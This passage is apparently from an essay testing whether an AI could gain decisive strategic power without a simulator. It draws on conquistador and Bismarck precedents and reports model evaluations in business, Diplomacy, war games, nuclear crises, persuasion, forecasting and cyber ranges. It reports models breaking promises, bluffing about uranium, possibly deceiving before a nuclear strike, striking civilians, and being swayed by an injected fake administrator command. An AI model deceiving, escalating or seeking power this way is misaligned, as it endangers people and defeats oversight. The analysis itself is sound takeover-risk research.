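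A strategist in a crisis also has to predict what one person will do, and averages are a poor guide to that. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned towards bombing the missile sites. Within a week he had chosen a naval blockade instead. If the Soviet government had relied on a model that perfectly captured his first reaction, it would have expected air strikes.

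A government could try to model a rival leader from speeches, past decisions and intercepted conversations. It would have far more material than the two-hour interviews that Park and colleagues used, but the leader, unlike their interviewees, would have strong reasons to mislead listeners. In Gartzke's example, the most valuable thing to know about an opponent is how much it would suffer by fighting, and an opponent that would suffer greatly has the most to gain from hiding it.

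## Human conquerors and statesmen who had no simulators

A common reply to the simulator objection is that humans have gained decisive power over other humans, and over other species, without exact simulators or millions of practice episodes, so these cannot be necessary for strategic dominance. Some past conquerors and statesmen, for example, won enormous power with no simulated opponents and less data than modern political scientists have.

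One clear exception refutes a claim that something is necessary. But the conquerors may have won for reasons that had little to do with strategy, or had some other training that an AI would lack.

### Three conquests

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, made the best-known case for this reply in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts in 2020. He describes three commanders who led small forces against much larger powers.

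| Commander | Started | Force | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | 1519 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | The Aztec empire, with several million people |
| Francisco Pizarro | 1532 | 168 soldiers | The Inca empire, which was larger still |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | 1506 | Usually about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers | The states that held the main ports of the Indian Ocean |

Cortés gathered allies on his way to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage. The Aztecs drove him out in the summer of 1520. He came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, and took the city. Pizarro invited the Inca emperor to a meeting, ambushed him, and ruled through him and later through puppet rulers. Albuquerque seized ports from enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque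 had completed his plan by 1513, but that is too early, since he failed to take Aden that year and secured Hormuz only in 1515.

Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains only part of the conquerors' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. This is only an intuition, since nobody can run the experiment. He suggests that the Spanish and Portuguese also had strategic and diplomatic cunning, which came from experience rather than talent. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports along the African coast. An AI might therefore need only a modest advantage of the same kind.

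*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, which Kokotajlo wrote after reading several histories, describes conquest as a process of persuading people to obey. A conqueror can start small, because each victory brings allies who help to win the next one. If every victory doubles an army, eight victories turn 500 men into 128,000. A commander with an 80% chance of winning each fight has a 17% chance of winning all eight. At 90% the chance is 43%, and at 95% it is 66%. Small edges compound much as they do in the gambler's ruin problem. But a commander's edge may come from weapons as easily as from skill, and we cannot tell which from the number of conquests.

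### What historians credit

Historians have become wary of asking how a few Spaniards beat huge empires. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, calls the question misleading because the conquerors belonged to complex alliances in which many groups pursued their own aims. By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards made up about 1% or less of the army at the final siege of Tenochtitlan. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians Dyck reviews, treats the city's fall as the culmination of a larger war among the region's peoples. Another, Matthew Restall, now regrets using the term "native allies", since local leaders often forged the alliances themselves.

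According to HistoryNet, Restall considers Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was lucky to survive a civil war among indigenous peoples. Grunberg (2022), in *Cuando Moctezuma conoció a Cortés*, a hostile review of Restall's book, replies that Cortés quickly recognised the latent revolt against Aztec rule and built a policy of alliances on it. He also placed himself above his allies, as the representative of a new legal order. The Tlaxcalans, his main partners, got rid of an old enemy, and the Spanish treated them better than others afterwards. But the Spanish ended up ruling them too, which suggests that Cortés's side gained more from the alliance.

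Camilla Townsend, another historian, considers technology the main reason the Spaniards won. She writes in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that Spaniards with steel armour, crossbows and horses were nearly invincible on open ground. In the last campaign they fought for several weeks before one of them died. Ships mattered even more, because they could bring endless reinforcements. Seven ships arrived in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521, and surrounding towns tended to change sides when they heard of such arrivals. Townsend concludes that if Cortés had failed, a later expedition would have succeeded.

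Kokotajlo thinks accounts like this can exaggerate how much the armour mattered, since many Spaniards swapped theirs for Aztec cotton. Kokotajlo and Townsend both say the expedition came close to destruction several times. Between 400 and 600 Spaniards died in the flight from Tenochtitlan. But Spain could replace them, and the Aztecs had no way of threatening Spain.

Disease is the other main explanation. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the AI Impacts essay, argued that smallpox and other European diseases were the main reason for the American conquests. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his successor, which started the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. In Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases, Europeans made few large conquests until the late nineteenth century. In response, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but removed that limit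 after reading more history. Epidemics played no part in Albuquerque's victories, and in Mexico they weakened Cortés's allies as well as his enemies.

If an epidemic cuts an empire's strength by 90%, an attacker who was outnumbered 10,000 to 1 is still outnumbered 1,000 to 1. But losing 90% of its people may reduce an empire's strength by far more than 90%, if the dead include its commanders and the survivors fight over the throne.

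The reply to the simulator objection holds whichever of these explanations is right, because Europeans also developed their ships and steel without exact simulators, and the epidemics required no planning. The explanations do weaken the stronger claim that an AI could win by cunning alone.

### How much was skill

The best test of Cortés's skill came when he fought other Spaniards. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him, with a force about twice the size of Cortés's. Cortés left part of his army in Tenochtitlan, surprised Narváez's camp, and recruited the survivors. This is only one battle, but the two sides had the same weapons and the same resistance to disease, so neither technology nor smallpox can explain his victory.

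Other stories of Cortés's cunning are less reliable because he wrote them himself. He claimed to have arrested Moctezuma about a week after reaching the capital in November 1519 and to have ruled through him for months. Townsend thinks the arrest happened the following April. The Spanish king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or lost a just war, so Cortés had a legal reason to report an early surrender. Yet he told nobody outside Mexico about his supposed triumph for five months. Restall said in Publishers Weekly's *Questioning the Conquest* (2017) that many of the "facts" he checked turned out to have been invented at the time.

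The Aztecs also planned well. Moctezuma had artists record the number of Spanish ships, men and horses, and messengers reported to him from every town on the Spaniards' route. Townsend argues that he avoided a battle outside the capital because even a victory, if costly, would have led his subjects to revolt. During the siege, Aztec canoeists learned to zigzag so that gunners could not aim at them, and once lured two Spanish boats into shallow water. The city still fell, because good strategy was not enough to make up for the Spaniards' advantage in technology and alliances.

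Failed expeditions receive much less attention. In 1528 Narváez landed in Florida and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four survived. The New York Review of Books recounts a Spanish mission to Virginia in 1570 whose translator, Paquiquineo, had spent four years in Cuba. After the ships left, he led a revolt that killed all but one of the Europeans, and Philip II cancelled further exploration of that coast. The case fits Kokotajlo's idea that experience of the other side matters, since here the local leader had that experience.

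If 40 expeditions each had a 10% chance of a great conquest, whoever led them, there would be a 78% chance that at least three succeeded, and later generations would study those commanders to explain their success. Kokotajlo replies that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and both fell. He also predicted a third case like Cortés and Pizarro before he looked for one and found Albuquerque. This is reasonable evidence against pure luck. But all three men had similar ships, weapons and methods, so their shared success is better evidence for the importance of these advantages than for individual brilliance.

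Long records are better evidence of individual skill. If 1,000 generals each fight ten even battles, about one of them will win all ten by luck. In 2017 Ethan Arsht used battles listed on Wikipedia to compare generals' results with what an average general would have achieved with the same numbers of troops. Napoleon came first by a wide margin, and he fought too many battles for luck to be a likely explanation. However, the method doesn't separate a general's skill from the quality of his soldiers, and Napoleon's soldiers were often very good.

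### Bismarck's diplomacy

Otto von Bismarck, who became chief minister of Prussia in 1862, had roughly the same technology and information as his opponents. Over nine years and three wars, he turned Prussia into the core of a German empire. In each war he made sure no other great power helped his enemy. Before fighting Austria in 1866, he made an alliance with Italy and encouraged France to stay neutral. Prussia had about 19 million people and Austria about 35 million, but Prussia won the decisive battle within three weeks.

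The Prussian king then wanted to take Austrian territory. Bismarck persuaded him not to, which left Austria with less reason to join France against Prussia later. In 1870 he shortened a telegram about the king's meeting with the French ambassador to make it sound insulting. France declared war, and the south German states joined Prussia's side.

Bismarck's dismissal lets us compare German diplomacy with and without him, which we cannot do for the conquistadors. He kept France without a great-power ally for nearly twenty years after its defeat. Emperor William II removed him in 1890, and his successors let a treaty with Russia lapse. By 1894 Russia and France were allies, although Germany was as strong as ever. Bismarck was partly responsible, because in 1887 he had stopped the German central bank from accepting Russian bonds as security for loans, which pushed Russia towards French lenders.

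Bismarck's critics give more of the credit to Prussia. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that the German empire was built more truly on coal and iron than on blood and iron. Prussian infantry in 1866 could fire several times as fast as the Austrians, and the general Helmuth von Moltke used railways to bring his armies together quickly. Bismarck was also lucky to survive when a student shot at him from close range weeks before the war with Austria. At home, his campaigns against the Catholic Church and the socialists left both stronger.

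The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in 1955 that Bismarck improvised and later pretended to have planned everything. If so, he is a better counterexample to the idea that strategists need long-range prediction. He kept several options open and took whichever suited the circumstances. His career is good evidence that such skill matters between states of similar strength, but it doesn't show that skill can overcome odds like those Pizarro faced.

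### Power over other species

None of these men had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, because each still had rivals he could not defeat. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk estimated that large premodern empires rarely grew beyond about 60 million people. The Mongols reached about 110 million and split within a generation.

Humanity's power over other animals comes much closer. People decide where chimpanzees may live, and no alliance of chimpanzees could reverse that. Our ancestors gained this power without practising in simulations, but it took them tens of thousands of years, and it is unclear how much individual intelligence contributed.

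Barak and Edelman argue that the more important difference is that humans are far better at passing on knowledge. They suggest that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later, not because he was cleverer. A 2007 study by Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues offers some support. They gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children and 106 chimpanzees. The two groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching somebody, the children got about twice as many right.

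If humans became dominant through shared knowledge, a single AI cleverer than any person may not gain a similar advantage over a whole society. But an AI, unlike a chimpanzee, can start with much of that society's knowledge, and its copies can share what they learn.

### What people had instead of simulators

The ability to learn from other people was one of several substitutes for a simulator. Evolution gave people a strong interest in who can be trusted and what others want, and they practise dealing with each other all their lives. Someone who deals with other people 20 times a day for 40 years has about 292,000 encounters. AlphaGo Zero played about 100 times as many games, but a person's encounters are with real people, so the reactions are always realistic. Hardly any of these encounters involve conquest, so a conqueror has to apply skills from ordinary life on a much larger scale.

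Future commanders also learned from people who had done the job. Cortés had spent about fifteen years in the Caribbean and had helped conquer Cuba. Pizarro could not read, but he had been on other expeditions and knew what Cortés had done. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) argues that both men's supposedly brilliant moves were mostly standard procedure. Over at least a century of expansion, Spaniards and Portuguese had learned to find an interpreter and a local ally, stage displays of violence, and seize the ruler.

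By Bismarck's time, some of this learning was more formal. Prussia's general staff studied past campaigns and held exercises, and its officers played wargames. The army therefore had crude simulators, but Bismarck had none for diplomacy.

In a broad sense, all of this is training, since many people tried things and others copied what worked. But it lacked the supports AlphaZero had. No commander could go back to an earlier day, and the enemy could change the rules. Critics therefore can't defend the simulator objection by calling human experience "training", because that would concede that a strategist can train without exact simulation, fixed rules or a clear reward. They can fairly answer that this training was slow and killed many people, and that an AI would still have to get such training from somewhere.

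Text is the obvious source. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a day, or roughly 2 million a year. They compare this with a model trained on a trillion tokens, which a person would need about 500,000 years to read or hear. (They give 5 million years, apparently by mistake.) The comparison leaves out what people learn by watching and acting, but it shows that a model can take in far more accounts of past conflicts than any statesman could.

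Those accounts have gaps, since much of what Pizarro knew was never written down, and they contain deliberate falsehoods. A model that treated Cortés's letters as accurate would predict that an emperor with a quarter of a million people around him might surrender to 500 strangers. Its training text may also include Townsend's reasons for doubting this, but it would have to determine which account was more believable. Training on accounts of negotiations also gives a model no practice at detecting that its own bluff has failed. A system that deals with many people at work could get such practice, much as Cortés did in Cuba.

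### How closely intelligence and power are linked

Even if an AI learned everything human strategists know, greater intelligence might not make it much more powerful. Barak and Edelman support this doubt with data from tests Swedish men took when they enlisted in the army.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 0.4 |
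| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 1.2 |

The average score for heads of large firms was higher than about 80% of men's scores, and the average for doctors was higher than about 88%. Yet the heads of large firms earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast, accurate thinking were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

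These tests could not have shown that, because scores run from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so the top score is only two standard deviations above average. The table also shows that the heads of larger firms had higher scores. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer (2014), who also used the Swedish tests, found that the heads of large companies had about the same cognitive scores as doctors and did better on other personal qualities.

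We can estimate how strong a link these figures imply. Suppose people become heads of large firms because of some mix of qualities, and those who do are the top one in 1,000 on that mix. They then average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean on it. If test scores have a correlation of *r* with the mix, their average score will be

3.37*r* standard deviations above the mean.

An average of 0.85 implies that *r* is about 0.25. Test scores would then account for only about 6% of the differences between people on the mix. Within the human range, intelligence helps people reach powerful positions, but other things matter much more.

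There is little reason to trust this result as a guide to a superhuman AI, because the data include nobody remotely like one. Taken literally, the result would put an AI ten standard deviations above the human average in intelligence only 2.5 standard deviations above average on the mix, a level about one person in 160 reaches. People with different test scores still think at similar speeds, need sleep and can be in only one place at a time. An AI could differ from them in all of these ways at once, and the enlistment tests measured none of them.

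Barak and Edelman expect the link to stay weak beyond the human range. They compare humans to universal computers, which can compute anything that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Once a computer is universal, the resources of the whole system matter more than the sophistication of any one part. But universality does not guarantee speed, and a commander needs the right answer before the battle ends.

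They also doubt that intelligence adds much to persuasion, because it helps little when a person tries to talk a dog out of a bone. That is true of talking, but people can get the bone in other ways and also control which dogs breed.

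## How general reasoning models perform in strategic tasks without a simulator

General reasoning models learn about war from text, without a simulator to practise in. If they can handle strategic problems anyway, a strategist doesn't need an exact simulator of conflict. Researchers have mostly tested this in games and simulated crises, which the models play without training in them. More recent tests involve real people and events.

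### How developers train these models

Training starts with text. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and training changes its weights to reduce

−log(the probability it gave to the actual next token).

If the model gave the right token a probability of 25%, the loss is 1.39, and at 50% it is 0.69. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar and facts. It also learns how people bargain, argue and explain their mistakes, because that helps it predict what they write.

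Developers then use reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable rewards, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a test. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2025, the model attempts each problem several times, and a checker gives each attempt a reward r of 1 or 0. The weight of attempt i in training is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

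If two attempts out of eight are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. DeepSeek reported that this training raised one model's score on a maths competition from 15.6% to 71%, without worked solutions to copy.

If all eight attempts at a problem get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. It also learns nothing if nobody can score the attempts, which is the case for most war plans unless developers trust an AI judge. Skill at strategy therefore has to come from training text or carry over from problems with checkable answers.

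Some of the reasoning skill a model gains from training in one subject seems to carry over to others. When Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model only on maths problems, reinforcement learning also improved its reasoning in other subjects, but training it to copy worked solutions made it worse at many tasks outside maths. However, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that when models were allowed hundreds of attempts per problem, the original models solved more problems than the versions trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that the training mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If that also applies to strategy, a model may get better at using ideas from its training text but invent few of its own, unlike AlphaZero, which invented many in Go. Both studies used models that are small by current standards.

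### Running a shop

Running a business requires many decisions whose effects appear late. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test from the company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for months of simulated time. It orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200, while the one person who tried the test finished with $844. But even the best models had runs that went badly wrong, for example because they acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't.

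In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 made about $8,000 in a harder version of Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Andon Labs, which created the benchmark, estimated that a good player could make about $63,000.

In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Employees looked for weaknesses, much as an opponent would, and talked Claude into giving them discounts and free goods. The shop lost money.

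### Diplomacy against other models

Cicero learned to negotiate in Diplomacy from records of human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including private messages, without any Diplomacy training. The software describes the board in words and lists the legal orders and nearby enemies. Each model tested played France in 20 games against six copies of the small model Devstral-Small.

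Larger models generally did better. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 41.2 points, and the lowest score was 29.4. The score combines years survived, supply centres held and a bonus for winning early. The margins of error of the top six models overlapped. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, even though the prompt listed the legal ones.

Performance also depended heavily on the instructions. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt to push Devstral-Small to attack, it won nine games out of ten as France instead of three. The model could play better than it did by default, but it needed advice from people who could test different prompts by replaying the same position many times, which nobody can do in a war.

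Another experiment had a model play Turkey in Diplomacy and told it to win over six hostile powers, all played by the small model Mistral-Small. Lying worked 11% of the time. Inserting a fake administrator's command into the message worked 31% of the time, though few human players would obey one. As with the program DORA, success against other programs can be misleading.

Duffy and colleagues also found that the four models whose promises they tracked broke 35% to 51% of them. Some of this was probably incompetence, because the count includes failures to act, and the models most often broke promises to support or attack, which require orders they frequently got wrong.

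It is also unclear how much good negotiation helps. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in a large set of human games. Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more territory, but the strongest correlation, for discussing specific moves, was only 0.24. That accounts for about 6% of the variation in players' gains, and part of the correlation may arise because players who are already doing well have more to discuss.

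### Secret forces on a small map

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) tested 15 models in a two-player war game on a 13-by-7 grid. Each side sees only the area around its own units and buildings. A player can win by destroying the enemy base with tanks, or by mining uranium, building a silo, finding the base and launching a nuclear weapon. The players can also send messages, threaten each other and offer peace.

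Of 54 matches, 46 ended with a nuclear launch and four with a tank attack on the base. Tank victories took 12 turns on average, and nuclear victories 19. Ricci suggests that the models tried tanks too rarely, but the 12-turn average leaves out tank attacks that failed.

In the only match that ended in peace, DeepSeek V4 Pro told its opponent that it had the 25 units of uranium needed for a launch, when it had 24. The opponent, which was well behind, accepted a draw. In the other matches, models turned down 13 peace offers and nearly all ceasefires.

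The game rejected 5.6% of actions as illegal. About 58% of these errors happened because the model lost track of hidden information and, for example, gave orders to a unit that no longer existed. The set-up contributed to this. Each turn, the model saw the current board, the results of the previous turn and past messages, but had no record of its own plans. Better memory might prevent many of these errors, as it helped GPT-6 Astra in ARC-AGI-3.

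GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches, but with so few matches its true win rate could be as low as 59%. Ricci also changed the rules several times during the study, accidentally left two tactical hints in the prompt, and included no human players.

### Nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next step. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match, from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. These are the results of the 18 games between different models:

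| Model | Wins with no deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but once a crisis turned nuclear, it often escalated further than it had signaled. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned to exploit this. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear strike on the 19th, when Gemini expected a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 may have been deceiving Gemini throughout, or it may have changed course only when it was about to lose.

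If deadlines made no difference, a swing as large as GPT-5.2's would still happen by chance about 6% of the time. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may explain the result.

The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games, and none of them chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Governments have avoided using nuclear weapons in every crisis since 1945, and they sometimes make concessions to end one, as the United States did in 1962 when it secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey. Payne's games are good evidence that models can bluff and exploit a reputation without special training, but they don't show that the same choices would work against a human government.

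A model can also fight in ways its owner could not accept. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with three models that are now old. All three attacked civilian objects. Gemini 2.5 averaged the fewest such strikes, at 0.9 per simulation, and Llama 3.1 the most, at 3.5. A government that obeys the laws of war would have to reject such plans, but an AI trying to seize power might not.

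### Planning with officers

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. In the first, a team of officers asked Donovan, a military system running GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed the problem about half an hour into play, but one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The delay nearly made them lose the game.

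In the second exercise, students drafted a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither they nor the AI brought up Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought they should have. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason abductively, the same limit that Hunter and Bowen proposed. But the students, who can reason abductively, missed Taiwan too, so the omission doesn't show that AI can't. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, before most reasoning models, and newer models have worked out the unstated rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

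Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. It is more useful as a warning that a team may do worse with an AI than without one if it puts too much trust in a plan that the AI presents confidently.

### Persuading real people

Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence adds much to persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against expert persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The researchers work at Oxford, two other universities and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

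Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the change in agreement compared with a non-political chat.

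| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their earlier conversations. Leaving aside the fundraisers, whom the researchers analysed separately, none of the 275 people in these policy debates had a larger estimated effect than the AI.

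Most of the AI's advantage came from writing faster and at greater length. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters, who were among the best in the world. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. In a spoken negotiation, the AI would probably lose much of its advantage.

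The result also held when participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Fundraisers who had worked for a firm that once raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

Among participants contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A propagandist would have to keep repeating the conversation, but someone who needs a vote, a signature or a surrender only has to persuade people briefly. The participants were also paid volunteers who, unlike an enemy's soldiers or diplomats, had no reason to distrust the person or program they were talking to.

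### Forecasting real events

In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still better than AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. In July, using a separate set of questions, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems about level with superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records.

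One cup is weak evidence that AI is better than the best people. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches. The forecaster thinks AI's main advantage is that it can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. As in the persuasion study, the AI wins by handling more information than a person has time for.

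Forecasting also has an advantage over war as a task for AI, because the right answer eventually becomes known and a program can score the forecast. Developers can even repeat the test on past events. They give a system only the information available before an event, see what it predicts, change the system and try again. But this can't show what would have happened if a government had acted differently, which a strategist needs to know.

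In an invented example, half of all crises are tense and lead to war 40% of the time, and the other half are mild and lead to war 5% of the time. Blockades don't change the risk of war in either kind of crisis, but governments impose them in 80% of tense crises and 10% of mild ones. War then follows 36% of crises with a blockade and 11% of those without. A forecaster who knew only whether there was a blockade could give perfectly accurate probabilities, but a government that used them to decide whether to impose one would wrongly conclude that blockades cause wars.

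Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" than on ordinary forecasting questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions, and they were preparing a better test. Meanwhile, The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting company Mantic has already worked for the British government.

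### A prediction that AI would not pull ahead

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think skilled forecasters are already close to the irreducible error, the uncertainty that remains even when the available information is used as well as possible.

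The usual way to score a forecast shows why this would leave little room for improvement. If an event has a true probability p, given what anyone could know, and a forecaster says q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

If the available information implies a 30% chance of an event, even a perfect forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.21, and someone who says 40% does only 0.01 worse. But if an obscure document would raise the probability to 90%, the smallest possible expected error for anyone who has read it falls to 0.09. An AI that reads much more than people do could therefore forecast better than them, even if they make perfect use of what they read.

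Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, objected that there was no reason to expect evolution to have made humans as good at forecasting as it is possible to be. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they don't regard human ability as biologically fixed, and that people improve with training, data and tools, including AI. They argued that forecasting, unlike chess, does not benefit from enormous amounts of computation. They wrote this before either of the 2026 results.

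The Metaculus Cup does not refute their forecasting prediction, because AI only narrowly beat individuals and the prediction is about large leads over teams. The prediction would be much harder to defend if AI kept improving and won the next several cups easily. In the persuasion study, AI clearly outperformed trained people, but on a different task, since changing one's mind about a policy or giving a few pence to charity does not really require acting against one's own interests.

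### Computer networks

The simulator objection is weakest for attacks on computer networks. While an attacker has an accurate copy of the target to rehearse on, it has a simulator with fixed rules. The reward is also clear, because a program can check whether each attack worked. The objection therefore gives no reason to expect AI to be weak at this part of conflict.

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are networks built for practice attacks. One simulates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's success rate is wide, from about 7% to 65%.

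The range has no active defenders, and models pay no penalty for setting off alarms. This could matter a great deal over 32 steps. Suppose a model with a 30% chance of finishing faces defenders who have a 5% chance of stopping it at each step. Its chance of finishing falls to

0.30 × 0.95³² ≈ 6%.

An attacker can also try more than one target. With 100 similar companies and a 6% chance of success at each, at least one attack would almost certainly succeed, unless the first victims warned the others. So the lack of defenders matters more when an attacker needs one particular network, such as an enemy's air-defence system, than when any victim will do.

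Defenders can use the same training methods and have an exact copy of their own network, whereas an attacker often has to guess how the target has set up its software. Once defenders fix a flaw, attacks that rely on it stop working. But millions of organisations run the same programs, and many are slow to install fixes, so an attacker's copy can stay accurate for a long time.

Winning a conflict also takes more than controlling a network. Shutting down a port's computers helps an invader only if the invading ships arrive before the staff restore the system or switch to paper.
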